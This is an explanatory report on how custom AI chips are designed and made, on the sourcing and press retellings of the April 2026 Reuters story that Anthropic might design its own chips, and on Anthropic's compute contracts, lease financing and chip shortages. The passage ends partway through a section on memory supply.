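# The April 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic might design its own AI chips, and what followed

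## What is a custom AI chip, and who does what in making one?

On 9 April 2026, Cherney and Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say*, that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, was considering designing its own AI chips. Their unnamed sources said it had not yet committed to a design or put together a team. Anthropic confirmed on 5 August that it planned to develop a chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). In October, a trade report in Design & Reuse, *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node*, named the South Korean company Samsung as the manufacturer. By early November the chip team had 15 people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026).

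### What an AI chip computes

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI models very efficiently but, as a trade-off, does other arithmetic less well. *AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives roughly this definition.

Most of the arithmetic in question is matrix multiplication. A model keeps the numbers it has learned, its weights, in large tables. To turn an input into an output, the chip multiplies rows of input numbers by columns of weights and adds up the results. Here are two inputs of two numbers each, one per row, and a table of four weights:

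$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 3\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 4\\ 5 & 2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}17 & 14\\ 11 & 8\end{pmatrix}$$

The 17 is 2 × 1 + 3 × 5, from the first row and the first column. The whole product takes eight multiplications and four additions. None of the multiplications depends on the result of another, so a chip with eight multipliers could do them all at once. Multiplying a single input by a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights takes 100 million multiplications, and a large model has many such tables. AI chips therefore consist largely of multipliers working side by side.

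The chip also has to fetch the weights from memory. In the example, it fetches four weights and uses each twice, once per input. With one input, it would fetch the same four weights and use each once, so the multipliers would do half the work for the same amount of fetching. If the memory is slow, the multipliers sit idle, so the speed of an AI chip depends on its memory as well as its multipliers.

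AI companies use this arithmetic for two jobs. Training makes a model from data; inference runs the finished model for users. Training asks more of a chip, and Norrie, Patil and colleagues (2020), in *Google’s Training Chips Revealed*, list the reasons. After each pass forward through the model, the chip must work backwards to find out how every weight should change, which adds computation, and it must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until then, which takes memory. The numbers need a wider range too. Inference can often make do with 8-bit whole numbers, which have only 256 possible values, while the corrections in training can be far too small or too large for that. Finally, many chips have to work closely together on one training job, whereas separate machines can answer separate users. (This last difference has shrunk since 2020, because the largest models now spread over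 several chips for inference as well.)

Google, where these engineers worked, began using its first AI chip around 2015. That chip did only inference, the easier job, and a chip for training followed around 2017.

### Chips for everyone and chips for one company

Most AI companies buy graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose parallel processors that were first used for graphics. Nvidia and AMD sell them on the open market, so a GPU has to suit many customers. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from an AI policy think tank, points out that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have special features for AI arithmetic, but also features for genomics and graph analysis. A company that only runs language models still pays for the genomics and graph features.

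A custom chip, also called an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), leaves such things out. Its designers choose the multipliers, memory and connections to fit one company's workload. Meta (2023) said it designed its own chip because GPUs were "not always optimal" for its recommendation models at the efficiency it needed. The best-known custom AI chip is Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), a descendant of the 2015 inference chip.

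A company can use custom chips that it didn't design. Anthropic already trains and runs Claude partly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, as Cherney and Seetharaman note. These are custom chips, but Google and Amazon decided what went into them. If Anthropic designed its own chip, it would make that decision itself.

### From architecture to tape-out

Engineers start with the architecture, deciding how many multipliers the chip will have, how much memory will sit on and beside it, which number formats it will handle and how the parts will connect. They design some components themselves and license ready-made designs for the rest from vendors.

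They also have to choose a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology, quite early. Manufacturers name nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer node with smaller transistors. According to IAPS, designers make an AI chip for a specific node, using a design kit from the factory that describes what the process can produce. Switching factories midway would therefore mean redoing much of the work. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), newer nodes also have more rules and restrictions, which raise the cost of design with each generation.

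The next step is logic design. Engineers use a specialised programming language to describe the circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL), specifying which numbers move between which storage cells at each tick of the clock and what happens to them on the way. RTL code looks like software, and at this stage it is about as easy to change.

Verification means checking that the design does what it should before the chip is manufactured. It happens alongside the design work and takes up a large part of the project. Engineers first simulate the chip in software. Later they load the design into an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can mimic other processors in hardware. They may also use formal verification, in which software proves that a circuit obeys a stated rule in every possible situation.

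*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes the limits of each of these methods. A simulation covers only the cases that somebody ran, and a formal proof covers only the rule that somebody wrote down, under the assumptions they made. If the engineers misunderstood what the chip was for, the proof can succeed even though the chip is wrong.

Verification takes roughly half of a chip project's time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of engineers by a seller of design software. Chip companies put in this much time because they can't patch a finished circuit the way they could patch a program. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs processors, says a single attempt at manufacture costs tens of millions of dollars.

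Physical layout turns the verified logic into geometry. According to Design & Reuse, engineers pick logic gates from a library, place them on the chip and route the wires between them, while keeping to the factory's geometric rules and to limits on area and timing. Software does much of this, but steps often have to be repeated. One changed line of RTL can shift the placement or timing of a large part of the chip, as Wang notes, and the engineers then have to repeat the physical checks. The result is a file that describes the chip's layout, and sending it to the factory is called tape-out.

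Designing one of the most advanced AI chips takes a year or longer, according to IAPS, which relied on conversations with people in the industry. A design from scratch takes longer than a revision of an older one. Google's record roughly fits: 27 months passed between its first and second TPU going into service, then 15 months between each of the next generations, though the work on successive generations may have overlapped. Synopsys' *What is ASIC Design?*, which covers custom chips of every kind, gives a wider range, from several months to over a year. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom recently designed an inference chip called Jalapeño in nine months, a speed that SiliconANGLE attributes to their use of AI for tasks that engineers used to do by hand. There don't seem to be good public figures for how long architecture, logic and layout each take, and because the stages overlap, it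 isn't clear what such figures would mean.

### From tape-out to volume production

The factory first makes photomasks from the layout file. A photomask works like a stencil. Light shines through it onto a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and leaves a pattern in a light-sensitive coating. The factory then etches away the exposed parts, adds new material and repeats the process with the next mask. This builds the transistors layer by layer, then the metal wiring on top of them. The process takes hundreds of steps, and a speck of dirt can ruin a chip.

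The steps happen in sequence. Wang quotes industry figures from 2021 of about 12 weeks on average for the wafer stage and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Given their age, these figures indicate the rough scale, not current production times at any factory.

The next step is packaging. A saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies. A package used to be little more than a protective case with connectors, but packages for AI chips also hold memory, which has to be very fast and very close to the processor because of the fetching problem in the matrix example above. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and connected vertically through the silicon. In advanced packaging, the manufacturer places these stacks right beside the processor die, often on a shared piece of silicon that carries data between them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC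 does this for Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, and puts six stacks of HBM around each processor.

Making the masks and wafers and packaging the chip takes about six months from tape-out, unless the customer pays extra for speed. This estimate is from Reuters, as relayed in TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC* (2025). It is consistent with the trade association ECIA's range of 12 weeks to more than six months, which depends on how complex the manufacturing and packaging are and how far the parts travel in between.

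The engineers then test whether the chip works by running it with real software at different voltages and temperatures, looking for faults that verification missed. Wang distinguishes this from production testing, which comes later and checks every unit for manufacturing defects. A chip with a flawed design can still pass production testing.

Companies rarely say how long the first kind takes. Sumability's *Meta Unveils Next-Generation AI Chip*, a second-hand summary, says Meta's second AI chip took just under nine months to go from first silicon to running models in production. That period covers more than testing, including work on the systems around the chip. Meta built a rack for up to 72 of these accelerators and designed the software along with the hardware, because the chip would have been of little use alone.

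The first version of a chip usually doesn't go into production. In the 2026 survey by Siemens EDA, only 5% of respondents from ASIC and similar chip projects reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024, and the great majority needed several rounds. These figures may be inaccurate because Siemens sells verification tools, the survey had only 320 participants from such projects, and they were reporting on their own work. But even if the true success rate were four times as high, most projects would still need a second tape-out.

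Many first versions still fail after all that checking. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* attributes much of this to interactions. Every block of the chip can be correct and the software can start up in emulation, but the product can still fail when the software, the power supply and a real workload first run together. Separate teams often check these parts, and some of the assumptions that connect them are never written down.

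After a failure, the engineers have to find the fault, correct the design and tape out again. If manufacturing takes as long as it did the first time, each round adds about half a year, plus the time needed to find the fault. A year of design, half a year to the first samples, a few months of testing and one correction add up to more than two years. *Design Conductor* gives 18 to 36 months for bringing a new leading-edge chip to market, with hundreds of engineers working on it. If Anthropic's project began around the time of its confirmation in August 2026 and moves at the usual pace, the chip would arrive between early 2028 and the summer of 2029.

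The last stage is volume production, which requires a factory with room for the order. A new factory takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), a paper from the SIA, the American semiconductor industry's association. For the first year or two, then, a customer can only compete for existing capacity.

### Who does which part

No AI company does all of this alone. The usual division of labour looks like this, though the line between the AI company and its design partner moves from project to project:

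| Work | Who usually does it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | AI company | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Logic design and verification | AI company with a design partner | Broadcom, Marvell as partners |
| Physical layout and tape-out | Mostly the design partner | Broadcom, Marvell |
| Software for all design stages | Seller of design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens |
| Manufacture | Foundry | TSMC, Samsung |
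| High-bandwidth memory | Memory maker | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Packaging | Foundry or a packaging specialist | TSMC |
| Testing of first samples | AI company with its design partner | |

The design partner, the least familiar of these, turns a customer's architecture into a design that a factory can make. It also supplies components that would take a newcomer years to develop. Counterpoint Research's *Highlights from Marvell‘s Analyst Day Conference, Santa Clara, CA* lists Marvell's offerings as high-speed data links, connections between dies, advanced packaging and power management. Marvell has also worked with all three memory makers on a version of HBM with a smaller, customised interface to the processor. Broadcom does comparable work for Google's TPUs.

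Anthropic's team of fifteen could hardly take an advanced chip from architecture to tape-out by the usual methods, but it could well write the architecture and direct a partner. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had about 20 chip engineers in October 2024, when it was already working with Broadcom and TSMC.

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC is solely a foundry and makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to Taiwan News. Samsung appears twice in the table because it runs both a foundry and a memory business.

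When the press writes that an AI company will "build its own chips", it almost always means that the company will design them. Fortune reports that OpenAI considered having its own factories but dropped the idea because of the cost and time. Nvidia has no factories either; TSMC makes its H100. If Anthropic designed a chip, it would still need manufacturing capacity at another company's factory and memory from one of three suppliers, and it would compete for both with the companies whose chips it uses now.

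## What did Reuters report, and on what evidence?

Only the first three of the ten sentences in the Reuters story of 9 April contain news, which Cherney and Seetharaman got from unnamed sources. The rest report a declined request for comment and give background, much of which Anthropic had published three days earlier.

| Claim | Source that Reuters gave |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is exploring the possibility of designing its own chips | Three unnamed sources |
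| The plans are at an early stage, and Anthropic may still only buy chips | Two people with knowledge of the matter, one person briefed on the plans |
| Anthropic has no committed design and no dedicated team | One of these sources |
| Run-rate revenue has passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 | Anthropic, earlier that week |
| Anthropic has signed a long-term deal with Google and Broadcom | None given, but Anthropic had announced it |
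| Meta and OpenAI are also seeking to design AI chips | None given |
| Designing an advanced AI chip can cost roughly half a billion dollars | Unnamed "industry sources" |

The only motive in the story is a shortage of AI chips, to which Anthropic and its rivals were responding. Reuters mentioned the shortage in the same sentence as its three sources, so it isn't clear whether the sources gave it as Anthropic's reason or the reporters added it as context. The shortage is only a partly convincing reason, because a new chip takes a long time to develop and would still need space at a foundry.

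The story had no timetable, manufacturer or design partner, and no word on whether the chip would be for training or inference.

### The three sources

Reuters didn't say whether any of its three sources worked at Anthropic. They could also have worked for a supplier, an investor or a firm that Anthropic had approached about the project. It's also unclear whether they learned of the plans independently. If all three heard about them from the same executive, their accounts are much weaker evidence than if each had seen part of the planning.

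All three sources supported the claim that the plans were early and that Anthropic might end up only buying chips. Only one said that there was no committed design and no team. Under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the agency's rules for its journalists, two or more sources are better than one, and reporters must never write "sources" when they have only one. A story that comes entirely from one unnamed person needs special authorisation, and that person must be trusted and have direct knowledge. The rules don't make clear whether this covers one sentence in a story with three sources. An older edition of Reuters' handbook (Reuters, 2015) called anonymous sources "the weakest sources."

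The sentence about the design and the team was the most specific thing Reuters reported about the project, but it had the least support, because Cherney and Seetharaman attributed it to one person. Nothing suggests that the other two sources disagreed. They may not have known, or may not have wanted to discuss it.

Reuters also tells its journalists to weigh a source's position and motive, which readers can't do without knowing who the source is. One possible motive is bargaining, since a customer that might design its own chips can press its suppliers for better terms. In an earlier case, *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, a February 2025 Reuters story reprinted by The Edge Malaysia, cited sources who said people inside OpenAI saw the company's chip as a way to increase its bargaining power with other chip suppliers.

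There's no evidence that anyone leaked Anthropic's plans for this purpose, and two facts count against it. Anthropic had just signed its deal with Google and Broadcom, so an important negotiation was already over. Someone who wanted to worry a supplier would also be unlikely to have stressed that Anthropic had no team to design a chip and might never design one.

We can infer very little from Anthropic's refusal to comment. OpenAI and TSMC also declined to comment on the 2025 story, and OpenAI later designed a chip with Broadcom.

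### What "run-rate revenue" means

Anthropic (2026) published the revenue figures on 6 April, in its announcement of the Google and Broadcom deal. Run-rate revenue is what a company would take in over a year if sales continued at their recent pace. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026), described Anthropic's formula, citing an unnamed person. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, to cover 364 days, and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income.

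Suppose that customers paid $1.85 billion for usage in the last 28 days and $0.5 billion in monthly subscriptions. In billions of dollars, the run rate would be:

$$13 \times 1.85 + 12 \times 0.5 = 24.05 + 6 = 30.05$$

These inputs are invented, but the split between usage and subscriptions is close to the one Anthropic later reported for the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic had taken in far less than $30 billion by April. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on Anthropic's share prospectus, puts its revenue at $4.6 billion for 2025 and $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The first-quarter figure is consistent with the run rate. If annualised sales rise from $9 billion to $30 billion over one quarter, revenue for that quarter is about $4.4 billion if growth is exponential and about $4.9 billion if it is linear.

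A run rate can also underestimate future revenue. In the second quarter Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion, an annual pace of about $46 billion. The April figure is good evidence that demand for Claude was growing very fast, and demand for chips with it, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic had $30 billion to spend.

### Where the half-billion-dollar estimate comes from

The story's cost estimate is for advanced AI chips in general. Reuters' industry sources said the money goes toward hiring skilled engineers and making sure the manufacturing process has no defects. Reuters didn't present the estimate as Anthropic's budget, which would have been hard to work out if the company had not yet committed to a design.

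Reuters had published a more careful version of this estimate in its 2025 story about OpenAI. That story, as reprinted by The Edge Malaysia, cited "industry sources with knowledge of chip design budgets" who said a new design for an ambitious, large-scale programme could cost $500 million for a single version of the chip. The necessary software and peripherals could double that.

The 2026 sentence includes none of these conditions. Cherney and Seetharaman may have asked their industry sources again or shortened the older estimate; the wording doesn't show which. The safest reading is that half a billion dollars is a rough figure for what an ambitious company would spend to design one chip, and that a working system costs more.

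A single tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars, which is a fairly small part of the half billion. Engineers' pay is presumably a much larger part.

In 2025, other outlets quickly presented the general estimate as OpenAI's own cost. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* put the possible cost to OpenAI at "upwards of $500 million", and SiliconANGLE (2025) called $500 million the estimated cost of designing the chip. Reuters had reported neither claim. The figure may not have suited OpenAI, whose chip team had 40 people at the time. Reuters wrote that OpenAI would have to hire hundreds of engineers to match the programmes at Google or Amazon, which sound more like the ambitious programmes in the estimate. Anthropic had no dedicated team in April 2026, so it was even further from a programme of that size.

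### What the retellings changed

The Next Web's *Anthropic is exploring building its own AI chips* (2026) appeared a day after the Reuters story and stayed close to it, repeating that the plans were at an early stage, that Anthropic might still only buy chips, and that Anthropic had declined to comment. It also correctly added that Anthropic uses Nvidia hardware as well as Google's and Amazon's chips, a fact Reuters had left out. But it stated as fact that Anthropic had no committed design and no team, although Reuters had only one source for this.

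BTW Media (2026) also said that Anthropic aimed to rely less on outside suppliers "like Nvidia". The Reuters story didn't mention Nvidia. The idea may have come from coverage of OpenAI, whose chip Reuters had described in 2025 as a way to rely less on Nvidia. It fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic already ran Claude partly on chips from Google and Amazon.

BTW Media made other changes too:

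- It turned run-rate revenue into "operating revenue", as if Anthropic had already taken in the $30 billion.
- It credited Broadcom with a $50 billion investment commitment that was Anthropic's own. This is an understandable slip, since Reuters wrote "the company's commitment" just after naming Google and Broadcom.
- It discussed the advantages of Anthropic "manufacturing its own chips", when Reuters had reported only that Anthropic might design them.

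Enterprise DNA, a training and consulting business, gave the higher figure in its retelling of the report. After citing the $500 million, it wrote that "some estimates" put the full cost above $1 billion, but it didn't name any. The most likely source is the 2025 remark that software and peripherals could double the cost, though doubling $500 million gives only $1 billion. Enterprise DNA also listed testing as an extra cost, while Reuters had included at least some spending to guard against manufacturing defects in the $500 million.

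Enterprise DNA inferred that Anthropic was considering its own chip to become less dependent on Google and Amazon. That is sensible, and more plausible than the inference about Nvidia, but none of Reuters' sources said it.

All three retellings kept the possibility that Anthropic would never design a chip, but shorter versions were more likely to omit it. NDTV's *Anthropic Exploring Possibility Of Designing Its Own AI chips* (2026) put an AI-generated summary above the Reuters text, and none of the summary's three points mentioned that Anthropic might only buy chips. One point also wrongly stated that Claude had generated over $30 billion in revenue in 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the year didn't reach that level until the third quarter.

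Another copy of the story, Reuters' *Anthropic May Build Its Own AI Chips Amid Shortages* (2026), opens with a sentence that the other copies lack. According to this sentence, Anthropic can afford to design its own chips "instead of relying on those from Nvidia, Google and Amazon". Cherney and Seetharaman had not reported that Anthropic was about to replace its suppliers, though the sentence, read alone, suggests it.

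The Next Web, BTW Media and Enterprise DNA all left out that the claim about the design and the team came from one person. This is probably the most important omission for judging the evidence, and it's harder to spot than a wrong number because the claim stays the same.

### Which claims could later events test?

A report like this can show, with reasonable confidence, how people close to a company described its plans at a particular time. Reuters knows who these people were, and readers have to trust its judgement of them. Cherney and Seetharaman didn't try to predict what the company will do, which this kind of report can't establish.

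The main claim, that Anthropic was exploring whether to design its own chips, is hard to refute because it would still have been accurate if Anthropic had dropped the idea in May. It is easier to confirm, and Anthropic's August announcement that it was building a chip team made it very likely that some exploration had come first, although a company could make that decision within a few weeks.

The claim that Anthropic might still only buy chips is harder to check. The August announcement doesn't contradict it, because a company that hasn't decided may later choose either way. Only internal records could refute it, by showing that Anthropic had already decided before 9 April.

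The claim with a single source is easier to test. A design contract from March, or a group of engineers already working full time on the chip, would disprove it. No such evidence seems to have come out, and the reports from July fit the claim. Liu, in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, cited three people with direct knowledge who said that early-stage work had begun, but still treated it as uncertain whether Anthropic would go ahead. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, reported that Anthropic had not committed to a design. If it hadn't committed to one by July, it probably hadn't in April.

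This is weaker support than it looks, because Constantin may have relied on Liu's reporting, and some of Liu's sources may be the same people who spoke to Reuters. There is less evidence about the team. According to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*, Anthropic said in August that it was hiring hardware and software engineers. That would fit a company starting from nothing or one that had put a few people on the project in the spring.

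Reuters' half-billion-dollar estimate was a rough figure for the whole industry, and nothing Anthropic has announced so far can confirm or refute it. Even the full accounts of a finished Anthropic chip would show only what one company spent.

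## Which chips does Anthropic depend on, and why are they short?

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, all of which it rents or leases from other companies. Until recently, outsiders knew the terms only from press releases and suppliers' disclosures. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

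The table lists the main cloud deals in the filing, based on *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Chips | Supplier | Signed | Size | Term | How Anthropic can get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainium | Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
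| TPUs | Google | March 2026, amended up to October | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google does the same |
| Nvidia GPUs | Microsoft | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a breach, or for any part that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Nvidia GPUs | SpaceXAI | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once the first months are over |

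If Anthropic spends less than the minimum in its contracts with Amazon and Google, it pays the difference. These contracts run for years after Anthropic could have its own chip, so that chip would add to the rented ones before replacing any.

Amazon's deal is the simplest. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. InterCapital, an investment firm, says Amazon will supply up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity in return. (The industry measures AI computing capacity by the electric power it draws.)

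The TPU supply is harder to follow because it involves several deals. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs. On 6 April 2026 it added "multiple gigawatts" of the next generation, starting in 2027. InterCapital puts the second deal at about 3.5 gigawatts and names Broadcom as designer and supplier. The filing lists the Google contract in the table and, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom. Google and others are due to supply more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. It isn't clear which announcement belongs to which contract. Zinner had the same problem with an earlier press figure of $200 billion for Google, which may or may not cover the same agreements.

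Microsoft's contract began as a $30 billion commitment in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The minimum is now 50% higher.

SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has grown fastest as a supplier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month. By October, the expected bill had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, starting in December. For comparison, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or about $3.3 billion a month.

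The SpaceX deal is also the least secure of the large deals. The fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can withdraw on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose a very large block of GPUs by the middle of 2027. SpaceX trains a competing model, Grok, and said in its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), that it can use its compute for its own AI products as well as sell it.

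Rijo counts up to about $206 billion of deals that depend on Nvidia's GPUs. Microsoft and SpaceXAI account for $165 billion of that, and the rest presumably comes from smaller cloud companies. Forkast reported one such deal, a six-year, $10 billion agreement for Nvidia hardware in Norway. AMD is the least documented of the four. Anthropic names AMD's GPUs in the filing but gives no amount or term.

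### How the TPU leases work

Anthropic doesn't buy its TPUs, and for more than a gigawatt of them it doesn't lease from Google either. The owner is a company called AI XPV Platform, which exists only for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains the arrangement in detail:

1. Anthropic commits to leasing the TPU racks for five years.
2. On the strength of that promise, investors led by the fund manager Apollo agree to lend AI XPV Platform $34.5 billion.
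3. The company buys the racks with this money, in about 16 stages as they are ready, and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. The racks serve as collateral.

The lenders mainly worry that Anthropic might stop paying, because it has grown very quickly but has no long record of steady income. Broadcom, which earns money from every TPU, therefore guarantees the $30 billion of senior loans, which are repaid first. Its exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion is junior debt with no guarantee.

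Suppose that Anthropic defaulted when the company still owed $20 billion to the senior lenders and $4 billion to the junior ones, and that the racks then sold for $12 billion. The senior lenders would get all $12 billion, and Broadcom would pay them the missing $8 billion. The junior lenders would get nothing from the sale. (Broadcom could also take over the lease instead of having the racks sold.)

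That difference in risk shows up in the interest rates. Most of the senior debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75%, while the junior debt pays 8.5%. If the $24 billion had cost 8.5% as well, the interest would have been $660 million a year higher:

$$24 \times (0.085 - 0.0575) = 0.66$$

Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on what Broadcom's guarantee is worth, because the senior lenders also benefit from being paid first. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, about twice Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's account is much more specific, and it matches what Cape Fear Advisors found in the filings of the companies involved (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

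Broadcom also lets Anthropic postpone up to $42 billion in equipment lease fees by paying with notes, which are promises to pay later, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion note left unpaid for three years would grow to about $1.31 billion.

Broadcom takes these risks because it sells TPUs. Anthropic couldn't count on the same help for a chip it developed with a different partner.

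### Why the press totals differ

Articles about the October filing gave totals from $475 billion to about $800 billion. Anthropic had left the total blank in that version, so reporters had to calculate it from the individual items.

| Figure | Where it appeared | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Fortune, 26 October | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus the estimate for 2028 to 2031 |
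| At least $475 billion | Fortune, 26 October | Cloud purchases only |
| Up to $750 billion | Fortune, 26 October | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Tom's Hardware and a newsletter, 28 and 29 October | TPU and GPU contracts together |
| $895.4 billion | Filing of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, without the estimates for later capacity |
| $900.9 billion | Filing of 10 November | The same, updated |

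*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the first figure, $417 billion. It can't be a full total, because the four cloud deals were worth a combined $389.9 billion in the October filing, and Broadcom's leases bring that to $551.1 billion. The upper figure, $567 billion, also includes $150 billion that Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver and at what price.

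The $800 billion figure appears in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It is probably the sum of two other figures, which add up to $796.4 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $475 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives $321.4 billion for leases that hadn't started by the end of June.

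Anthropic's own newest figure for its compute commitments is $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and about half of the total before the end of 2030. Some of it may never fall due. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the slightly earlier total belonged to agreements that a party could end, or that depended on conditions such as a supplier finding financing. The SpaceXAI deals presumably make up a large part of the $213.8 billion.

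### What Anthropic tells investors about its suppliers

In the filing, Anthropic wrote that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It also described a conflict of interest with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute, own shares in it and sell AI products that compete with Claude. They could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini quotes the filing, and they could learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete with it.

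A warning like this isn't evidence that a supplier has held chips back, because companies have to list risks in a prospectus and their lawyers tend to list everything. But the conflict is real, because when TPUs are scarce, Google has to decide how many go to its own Gemini models and how many to Anthropic.

Anthropic's stated remedy is Anthropic Direct, a programme under which it leases data centres and equipment more directly instead of renting finished cloud capacity. Other companies will find the land and power and run the buildings, although Forlini describes the programme as Anthropic setting up its own data centres. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. It expects Direct to "represent a growing share" of its compute spending.

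Anthropic would need somewhere to run its own chips. Amazon and Google built their clouds partly around their own chips and have little reason to make room for a customer's. A building that Anthropic leases directly would be a more natural place. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases, so a site that opens with TPUs could hold other chips later.

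The filing also bears on what kind of chip would help most. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing, and most went to research and development. A chip used only to serve customers would therefore have handled the smaller part of this spending. But researchers also run finished models often, so an inference chip could do some of their work too.

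### Why AI chips are short

Reuters mentioned a shortage in April without giving evidence for it. The clearest evidence is now in Anthropic's accounts, which show that it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter, about half of its total compute bill. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. Short-term contracts usually cost more even without a shortage, because the owner soon has to find another customer. But a company wouldn't normally buy half of its compute this way if it could get enough on better terms.

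Part of this shortage is specific to Anthropic. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's products for programming and office work, surprised the company in 2026. Its planning also made a shortfall likely if business went well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if demand disappointed. EconoTimes reports that Amodei also said a company that orders too little loses customers to competitors. Over the next three months, Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled. No supplier could have kept up, because making and packaging a chip takes about half a year even after its design is finished.

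The rest of the shortage affects the whole industry. A working AI chip needs four things, and the scarcest of them sets the limit:

$$\text{chips in service} = \min(\text{processor dies},\ \text{packaging},\ \text{memory},\ \text{power})$$

**Foundry capacity.** Anthropic has four kinds of chip, but TSMC makes the main processors for all of them. Having several suppliers protects Anthropic if one raises prices or runs late, but gives it much less protection against a capacity shortage at TSMC, where Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD compete for the same advanced production lines. TSMC's management says a new factory for such chips takes two to three years to build, then more time to ramp up production. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck.

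Advanced packaging requires different equipment from making the processor, so finished processors may have to wait for a place on the packaging line. TSMC dominates this step as well.

**Memory.** Micron, one of the three makers of HBM, has said that a given amount of it takes up about three times as much wafer as ordinary memory, partly because of losses in stacking. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of coming out right, only 89% of the stacks work:

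$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.89$$

Making more HBM also means making less ordinary memory in the same factories, so memory companies have to weigh AI customers against phone and computer makers.

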